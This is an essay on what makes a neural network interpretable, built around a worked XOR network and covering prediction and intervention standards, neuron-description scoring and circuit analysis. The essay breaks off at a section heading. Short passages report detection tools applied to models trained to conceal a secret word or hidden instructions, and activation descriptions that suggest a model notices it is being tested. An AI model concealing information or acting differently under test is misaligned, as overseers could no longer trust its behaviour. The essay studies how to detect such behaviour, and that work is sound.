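# When a neural network counts as interpretable, and how far an explanation can differ from the network it explains

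## What it means to explain a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers through many small calculations. The inputs might encode the pixels of an X-ray or the words of a question, and the outputs might represent a diagnosis or the next word of a reply. Engineers choose the general structure of the calculation, but they do not write the rule that connects inputs to outputs. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the constants in the calculation until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network may work very well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how. Interpretability researchers try to explain how such networks work, but they disagree about what would count as success.

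The small calculations happen in units, which are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and one more constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The number a unit produces for a particular input is its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the designers do not decide in advance what their units should compute. Anyone who has the file can still read every weight and work out every activation.

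As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, natural scientists work with imperfect instruments, whereas someone studying a neural network can observe it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any internal value at will, yet still does not understand it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, give the usual reason, which is that so many units interact that scientists cannot easily map their activity onto anything recognisable in the data.

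### A network small enough to read

The point is easier to see on a network with two hidden units. Its inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and it computes:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Four inputs are possible, so one can simply try them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

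The output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and it is often used in teaching because no single weighted sum of the inputs can compute it. A sum that gives 0 when both inputs are off, and 1 when either is on alone, has to give 2 when both are on. The unit h1 gives this 2 in the last row, and h2 is used to cancel it. *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, a set of lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2020), takes the same hidden layer from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

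Suppose someone receives the network as a list of its weights and biases: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2. Together with the wiring diagram, these eight numbers determine every output, but the list doesn't include the description "the inputs differ". A reader can find that description by running the four possible cases and noticing the pattern. This method is impractical when there are many possible inputs. A network that takes black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 of them, a number with 237 digits.

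Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels of description, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr, to identify what is missing. At the implementation level, the XOR network multiplies and adds numbers. At the algorithm level, it counts the inputs that are on, checks whether both are, and subtracts. At the task level, it computes whether the inputs differ. Researchers studying a trained network start with essentially all of the implementation and work to find the algorithm and the task.

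### One word, several meanings

Researchers were calling models interpretable long before they agreed on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that researchers used the word for several different ideas. He sorted these into transparency (how does the model work?) and explanations that people construct after training (what else can we learn from the model?).

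Transparency can apply to a whole model, to its parts or to how it was trained. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A person could do this for the XOR network with a pencil in about half a minute. Later researchers widened the term to include how well a person can predict a network's outputs from an explanation. This sense is more useful for networks that nobody could work through by hand.

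A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive reading. In the example, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 if both are. Lipton warns against taking such readings at face value even in very simple models. The meaning of one part can depend on parts the reader isn't looking at. If a model computes flu risk as a weighted sum of its inputs, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

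*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure rather than the trained network. For a linear model, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but nobody can prove this for modern deep networks. The hidden weights of the textbook's XOR network were set by hand. If training had found the same weights, the network would be just as easy to follow, but we might still not know why training had arrived at them.

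Explanations made after training include captions written by a second model, images that strongly activate a given unit, lists of similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input whose change would most affect the output. Lipton thinks these can be useful without showing how the model works, and notes that humans are interpretable only in this way, if at all. But he is wary of them, partly because moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. In one system he discusses, a model was trained to describe a game-playing agent's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Nothing in that training ties the descriptions to what the agent is doing, even if they sound sensible.

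A case that Lipton retells shows why people want more than accurate outputs from a model. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia gave asthma patients a lower risk than others. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. Test scores would not have revealed this problem, because the model was right about past patients.

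Lipton also argues that no kind of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can be harder to follow than a compact network. He concludes that researchers must define interpretability before they can meaningfully claim that a model has it.

### From one explanation to a clearer one

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that neural networks are already explained. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification of an image can be deduced from all of its weights, its wiring, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. On a long-standing philosophical account, a valid deduction from true, law-like premises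 is an explanation. A million more premises would make the deduction tedious, but it would still be a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues make the same argument for explanations in terms of statistics, causes and mechanisms.

Complexity can keep people from understanding an explanation, and whether it does depends partly on the person. An engineer may follow an account that a radiologist cannot. On this view, interpreting an explanation that is hard to understand means producing an easier one, together with some account of how the two are related.

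The new explanation can relate to the old one in several ways, and the small XOR network illustrates the main ones. An interpretation is *local* if it covers only some of the cases that the old explanation covered. When x2 is 0, for example, the network copies x1, so "y equals x1" fully describes those two rows. An interpretation is *approximate* if its outputs are similar but not identical to those of the old explanation. For example, "the output is 1 if at least one input is on" is right in three rows out of four. An interpretation is *isomorphic* if it changes only the form of the old explanation, for instance by replacing the formulas with a tree that checks x1 and then x2.

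Researchers sometimes train a decision tree to copy a network's outputs, because many people find trees easier to read. But Erasmus and colleagues note that copying a useful network tends to produce a very large tree. Pruning the tree makes it readable again but less accurate.

Beisbart and Räz object that the distinction between explaining and interpreting is stipulative. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable are trying to understand the network, not to simplify an explanation they already have. This seems right as a point about usage, since few people who ask why a network rejected their loan application would accept a printout of its weights. But the account by Erasmus and colleagues is still useful without its terminology. It shows that the value of a readable description of a network depends on how the description relates to the full calculation, and that someone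 has to say what that relation is.

The terminology has not settled since. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish the terms differently again, so that interpretability concerns the structure of a model and explainability concerns whether one can connect that structure to knowledge of the subject. In their sense, knowing that h2 detects two active inputs would make the XOR network interpretable, and knowing that the inputs are the two switches of a staircase light would begin to make it explainable. Here, *explanation* means a statement, algorithm or simpler model that someone offers as an account of why a network behaves as it does, whether or not the account is good.

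### Five things to fix

Whether a network is interpretable depends on five things that the person asking must settle first. The XOR network shows how each one can change the answer.

The *audience* comes first, for the reason Erasmus and colleagues give. "The output is the parity of the inputs" explains the network to a mathematician but to few other people. Audiences also ask different questions. Beisbart and Räz report the philosopher Carlos Zednik's proposal that a system's creator typically wants to know how it gets from input to output, while a person subject to its decisions is more likely to want to know why.

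Explanations also differ in the *behaviour* they explain. One might want to explain the exact value of y, only whether y is above one half, or why h2 stays at zero in three of the four rows. An explanation of one may not work for the others.

Whether an explanation is correct depends on the range of inputs it covers. "The output is 1 when the inputs differ" holds in every row of the table, but it fails for the same network if the inputs may be any numbers. With both inputs at 0.5, they agree and the output is 1. With inputs of 2 and 0, they differ and the output is 0. For non-negative inputs, a better description is that the output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then falls as the sum increases further.

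The fourth thing is the *standard*, the test that the explanation has to pass. Someone may require only that the explanation give the right outputs, or may also care about how it produces them.

The last is the *tolerated error*. Training rarely produces round numbers, and a trained version of this network might output 0.97 where the table has 1. The XOR description would then be slightly off, but correct to within 0.05. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that one also has to choose how to measure precision, and this choice can decide whether an explanation is accurate enough. The explanation "at least one input is on" is right 75% of the time if all four input combinations are equally common, and 99.9% of the time if both inputs are on only once in a thousand cases. Its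 largest error is 1 in both cases.

Once these five are specified, a network is *interpretable* if it has an explanation that the audience can understand and that meets the standard, within the tolerated error, for that behaviour on those inputs. This definition depends on human purposes and abilities, but it does not make interpretability a matter of taste. Beisbart and Räz similarly say that people weigh the aspects of interpretability differently, but that whether someone has properly dealt with a particular aspect is a question of fact.

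### The same outputs by different steps

An explanation can match every output of a network without describing how the network computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. The steps match when, at each layer, the values that the explanation implies are close to the network's activations over a stated set of inputs.

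Here are two explanations of the XOR network. In the first, the network counts the inputs that are on, checks whether both are on, and subtracts twice the result of the check from the count. In the second, it checks whether x1 is on alone, checks whether x2 is on alone, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. Both explanations reproduce the last column of the table, so both are behaviourally faithful. In the first, the count equals h1 and the result of the check equals h2 in all four rows. The second needs a step that distinguishes x1 being on alone from x2 being on alone, but the hidden layer has no such step. In both cases h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so nothing after the input layer shows which input was on.

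A third explanation, often given in textbooks, describes XOR as "at least one input is on, and not both". The second half matches h2. The first half has the value 1 in the last row, where h1 is 2. The explanation fails there if the values must be equal, but fits if any positive value of h1 counts as "at least one". An explanation's faithfulness therefore depends on how we translate between the network's numbers and the explanation's terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has one ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, and that all others should be measured against it. Even with two hidden units, measuring the match takes more than looking up the activations.

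A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers take the network to represent in its activations. For example, h2 represents the feature "both inputs are on". In large networks, features generally do not correspond to single units, and researchers have to find them. A *circuit* is a part of the network, including its connections, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour, as h2 and its connections are for the 0 in the last row. An *intervention* means setting an internal value by hand, or copying it from a run on another input, and observing the effect. Setting h2 to 0 while both inputs are on changes the output to 2, as the counting explanation implies. Nothing in the explanation with the two separate checks corresponds to h2, so that explanation implies nothing about this case.

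Researchers judge explanations by four main standards. The first is prediction, or whether a person who has the explanation can tell what the network will output. The second is intervention, or whether changing a value inside the network changes the output in the way the explanation implies. The third is length, or whether the explanation takes fewer bits to write down than the thing it explains. The fourth is whether someone can use the explanation to prove something about the network's behaviour, or at least calculate an estimate of it, without running every input. Such a proof or estimate is unnecessary for the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs, but the network with 2^784 possible inputs has too many to run.

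## Prediction as the standard

Under the prediction standard, an explanation of a network is good to the extent that it improves a person's predictions of the network's outputs on inputs not used to build the explanation. The improvement is the person's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. A person who knows only that the XOR network outputs 0 or 1 will guess right about half the time on its four input pairs. Once they know that it outputs 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they match, they will be right every time, a gain of 50 percentage points.

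The test must compare people's predictions with and without the explanation, because some networks are easy to predict anyway. If a network approves 95% of loan applications, a person who always guesses "approved" is right 95% of the time. The test must also use new inputs, because otherwise a list of the network's past answers would pass. This standard is looser than Lipton's original notion of simulatability, since the person only has to predict the result, not follow the network's calculations.

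### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned this idea into a programme of experiments. They complained that researchers mostly recognised interpretability by feel, and proposed three levels of testing. The most demanding level tests the explanation with experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding level gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding uses no people, only a formal stand-in such as the sparsity of a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this level most appropriate once human experiments had validated the stand-in.

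Prediction tests belong to the middle level. In *forward simulation*, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking the person what to change in the input to get a different output. In later studies, the experimenter usually changes the input and the person predicts the new output. For the XOR network, the person might learn that (1, 0) gives 1 because the inputs differ, and then predict the output for (1, 1).

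*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the counterfactual test as two predictions by the same predictor P. The first, P(x, y, x′), uses the original input x, its output y and the edited input x′. The second, P(x, y, e, x′), also uses the explanation e. This is the only difference, so any gain in accuracy comes from e.

An explanation can sound fine and still fail the test. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a language model explains that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct. Scoring is harder when the output is a summary or an essay, because no explanation will let a reader predict the exact words. At best,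 it narrows the possibilities, for instance to summaries that mention a particular event.

### What people could predict

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first human tests designed to isolate the effect of an explanation. Earlier experimenters had sometimes asked people to predict a model's output on the same cases that the explanations were about, and many explanations reveal that output. Hase and Bansal used two small neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They chose cases so that each network was wrong as often as it was right, so people could not reliably predict its output by working out the true answer.

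In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's response to edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of the original inputs. The 32 students, all with some training in computing or statistics, gave 2,166 responses across five explanation methods.

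Only two results were clear. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs around one input, raised average accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, from 71%. The prototype method, which points to a similar stored example, raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by about 10 points, give or take 9, from 63%. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons from the same responses, and at their threshold for significance one in twenty would pass by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error are also wide enough that some of the other methods may well help.

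A network rated a review positive, and a method called Anchor explained the rating with one condition, that the review contained the word "bittersweet". When "teary" replaced that word, the network's rating became negative. The explanation might have been true of reviews containing "bittersweet", but it gave no basis for predicting the rating of the edited review, which no longer contained the word.

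The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions by the students. On film reviews, moving from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do with an explanation.

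*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on what else improves when people can predict a model. The 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a constant and adds up the results. The model had either two features or eight. Some participants saw the constants, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

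People who saw the constants of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its constants hidden, although following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. Participants also saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the constants corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

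Information overload seems to be the reason. In the third experiment, where people estimated prices before seeing the model, those who saw the constants corrected the mistake better than before. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layout essentially eliminated the difference between clear and black-box models. The experiments used linear models and lay users, so the results may not carry over to engineers studying networks. But they show that predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that the output is wrong, and the prediction standard measures only the first.

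Language models now often make the predictions instead of people. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, predicted how other models would respond to edited prompts. Seeing those other models' explanations of their own behaviour did not improve the predictions. When the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false. The value of an explanation can therefore depend on what its reader could already predict.

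### Scoring descriptions of single units

A language model has far too many units for anyone to test descriptions of them all on students. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. First, GPT-4 receives passages of text with one unit's activations on them, and writes a short description such as "days of the week". Then GPT-4 receives only the description and some passages, and predicts the unit's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.

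In the XOR network, unit h2 has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the four rows. The description "both inputs are on" predicts these activations exactly and scores 1. The description "at least one input is on" predicts 0, 1, 1 and 1, and scores 0.33. But if the scoring used only the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), both descriptions would score 1.

OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 units of a GPT-2 model. Most of the descriptions scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI took this to mean that each of these accounted for most of its unit's strongest activity. It also warned that the descriptions capture correlations and might fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

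Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They wrote sentences containing things each description covered, and searched a large body of text for other things that activated the unit. On average, the unit responded to only 64% of the test cases its description covered, and the description covered only 50% of the cases the unit responded to. The unit described as "days of the week" did not respond in a sentence about Thursday but did respond in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 units, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

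The cause is the same as in the XOR example. The original score used ten passages, the five that activated the unit most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description says "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake will show only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost certainly get a perfect score. Using new passages doesn't solve this if they rarely include the cases where the description is likely to fail.

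Researchers have since moved from single units to features extracted with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two newer methods have also made scoring cheaper. In *detection*, the scoring model only has to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that these methods cut the cost of processing 1.5 million features from about $200,000 to about $1,300, and that their scores correlate at 0.61 with the older ones.

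The tests that use less compute have a problem with the other half of the criterion, which compares an explanation with having none. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. The site cuts each positive example so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Across 500 features, this rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing.

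Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in the negative examples were instead placed at random, the rule's lead would shrink to a difference that could be chance (0.880 against 0.838). But a rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and that score doesn't depend on where the marks are. There is little sign that the language models were exploiting these cues. On passages cut at random places, a commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given descriptions shuffled between features. So the descriptions contain real information, but a high fuzzing score doesn't show this unless someone also reports what a predictor could score without them.

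The scores are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For the original simulation score on one small model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best-explained features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A claim that a particular feature has a good explanation should therefore be based on scores from several draws. According to *DECODE* (2026), even a reliably low score is ambiguous, because the description may be bad or the autoencoder may have picked out something that has no simple description.

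### Models that put activations into words

A newer approach trains a language model to interpret activations directly, without using a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from one model into another and trained the second to answer questions about them, such as whether the original text was positive or which words came next. They tested this second model, the oracle, on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without outputting it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method for examining a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

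The experimenters planted the secrets, so they knew the right answers, which is rare in this field. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some of the usual tests a model could do as well by reading the original text as by reading the activations. The experiment addresses this concern because the secret word appeared nowhere in the prompt. However, the oracle missed the secret word about four times in five, and on one of the three secret-keeping tasks a method that didn't use the model's internals did better.

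Questions need someone to ask them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. One, the verbaliser, turns the activations at a single layer into a few lines of English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the English and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards both for a small squared error between the original and the recovered numbers. The score is

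1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation),

so 0 is no better than the average and 1 is perfect. After an initial stage in which the copies learned from ordinary text summaries, scores were 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is a prediction test in which the reconstructor is given the explanation and has to predict the activations. It has the right baseline, but the reward doesn't require the English explanation to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can carry enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation represents.

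The hidden layer of the XOR network takes only three states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Suppose a verbaliser described them, in that order, as "exactly one input is on", "both inputs are on" and "no input is on". All three descriptions would be false and would mislead anyone who read them as English. A reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser would still learn which phrase went with which state and score a perfect 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues penalise the verbaliser for drifting from its initial style, which keeps the text readable but does not ensure that it is true.

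In practice the descriptions are only partly true. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king of that dynasty who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes rather than details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training, although the reconstruction score keeps rising. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who built a closely related system. Its descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at sorting them into categories.

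So researchers check the descriptions in other ways. One description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote it to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. They also found that descriptions from test conversations mentioned being tested more often than descriptions from real ones did. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracks whether prompts look artificial would give the same result, so the comparison does not show that the model believes it is being tested.

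*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses known facts, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers ask a model for the fact in 32 ways, each once from the essay and once from descriptions of the model's activations. This restores the comparison in the original criterion, and the predictor has to read the descriptions as ordinary language.

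### The lookup table

A more basic objection than these measurement problems is that a description can predict a network's outputs perfectly without explaining the network. A table of the XOR network's four inputs and outputs lets anyone predict all four cases, and so does the rule "the inputs differ". Both improve on guessing by 50 percentage points, but the table doesn't state the pattern or show how the network produces it.

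The standard requires predictions on new inputs, which a table of past cases can't provide. If the XOR network's two inputs can each be only 0 or 1, there are no new cases to predict, because all four possible pairs are already known. If the inputs can also be 2, there are five new pairs.

| x1, x2 | Network's output | "1 if the inputs differ, otherwise 0" | "1 minus the distance of the sum from 1" |
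|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2, 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The four-row table gives no output for any of these five new inputs. "The inputs differ" gives the wrong output for all five. The description in the last column gives the right output for all five, as well as for the original four. Testing on new inputs has therefore distinguished three explanations that looked equally good.

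Testing an explanation's predictions on new inputs rules out a lookup table only if the table omits some inputs in the range we care about. A defender of the table can add the missing rows, and a complete table leaves no new inputs in that range to test.

Nobody could write down a table for the picture-reading network, with its 2^784 possible inputs, but an exact copy of the network would be right on every input and explain nothing. We might rule out the copy by requiring that an explanation let us predict the network's output with less work than running it. Researchers who use explanations to prove things about networks have made this requirement precise. But a smaller network trained to imitate the first can meet it and may be just as hard to understand. The four-row XOR table also meets it, since finding a row takes less work than doing the arithmetic.

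The remaining reply is to accept the result and say that we only wanted prediction. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network mostly needs to know what it will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hold that people's behaviour, not the designer's intuition, should define what is interpretable. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) chooses simulatability because it captures how useful an explanation is. On this view, a table that covers every case a user will meet is a very good explanation for that user.

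If only the outputs matter, the counting account of the XOR network and the account with two separate checks are equally good, although only the first matches the hidden layer. Requiring predictions of the activations as well would distinguish them, but a longer table could list those too. The difference may not matter to a user who will never look inside the network, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change one part of it and know beforehand what the change will do.

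### Correct explanations that do not help

Prediction may also not be necessary for an explanation to be correct. The people who saw all eight constants of the apartment model had a complete and correct account of how it worked, but it was too much for them to use. They were worse at guessing the model's predictions than people in the other groups, including those who saw no constants. A true explanation also can't improve the predictions of a reader who can already predict the network.

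Some explanations are about something other than the output. For example, "h2 stays at zero unless both inputs are on" correctly explains three zeros in the hidden layer, but on its own it doesn't help anyone predict y.

The standard can handle the last case if we test an explanation on the behaviour it is about, which here is the value of h2. The other two cases count against the standard only if we treat a lack of improvement as proof that an explanation is false. It is safer to treat it as a sign that the explanation is false, redundant or too hard for that reader, and then to find out which. A wrong prediction is more serious. If a reader correctly works out what an explanation implies for an input within its stated range, and the network's behaviour differs from that prediction by more than the tolerated error, the explanation is wrong about that input.

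## Interventions as the standard

An engineer who wants to change part of a network needs an explanation that covers the effects of that change. Woodward (1997), a philosopher of science, makes a similar demand of explanations in general. He argues that a good explanation shows both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed if the conditions cited in the explanation had been different. For example, a formula for the strength of an electric field explains the field partly because it also gives the field's strength under other conditions.

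The interventionist standard requires more than the account that Erasmus and colleagues relied on, in which any valid deduction from true, law-like premises is an explanation. In *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, Rescorla (2018) extends the standard to psychology, arguing that psychologists explain behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered a person's psychological states. Researchers studying a neural network can carry out such interventions cleanly, which psychologists can rarely do.

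Under the intervention standard, an explanation is good to the extent that changing a value inside the network changes the output in the way the explanation implies. A full printout of the weights meets this standard perfectly, so we must also require that the audience can understand the explanation.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Researchers often look for a concept in a network by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept. But the rest of the network may not use that information.

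Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the XOR network, h3 = x1, and give its connection to the output a weight of 0. A probe can recover x1 from h3 with perfect accuracy, but setting h3 to 0, 1 or 1,000 leaves the output unchanged. No amount of data on how h3 varies with the inputs would reveal that h3 has no effect on the output, whereas a single intervention would suggest it and a few more would confirm it.

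### Removing and swapping values

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which means overwriting an activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. If the network then does worse, it was relying on that activation. Common replacement values are zero, the unit's average activation, and its activation on some other input.

The choice matters even in the XOR network. Setting h2 to zero gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four rows, so three of the four are still correct. Setting it to its average activation, 0.25, gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, none of which is correct. The later parts of a network often depend on a unit's usual value, and zero can be far from it.

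*Swapping* gives more specific information. The researcher runs the network on one input, the *source*, and stores an activation. They then run it on another input, the *base*, and replace the corresponding activation with the stored one. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving one activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence, that activation matters for recalling where a landmark is.

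### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used both tools to explain how the small version of the language model GPT-2 completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

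Their explanation is about *attention heads*, the parts of the model that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to the circuit. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use this to steer the last heads in the chain, the "name movers", away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. They found these heads by working backwards from the output, using *path patching* at each stage. This form of swapping changes a head's value only along chosen connections, which separates the head's direct effect on a later part of the model from effects that pass through other heads.

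To test the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but not the information about which name occurs twice. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model and F(C) the same for the circuit. They set three tests.

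*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, and researchers usually quote this result as 87% faithfulness.

*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either is sufficient, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but leaves out half of the explanation. The test for completeness is to remove the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the model M, and check that |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| stays small for every K. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which Wang and colleagues built sets one head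 at a time to make the difference as large as possible. These sets gave differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence).

*Minimality* requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v after K clearly changes the circuit's performance. Every head met this criterion, but removing some of them changed performance by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

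Completeness mattered in practice. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. A smaller circuit without these backup heads scored 0.1 on faithfulness (lower is better), at least as good as the full circuit's 0.46. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups of them showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

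Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model avoids whichever name has occurred twice, a second "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

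### How the method of removal changes the score

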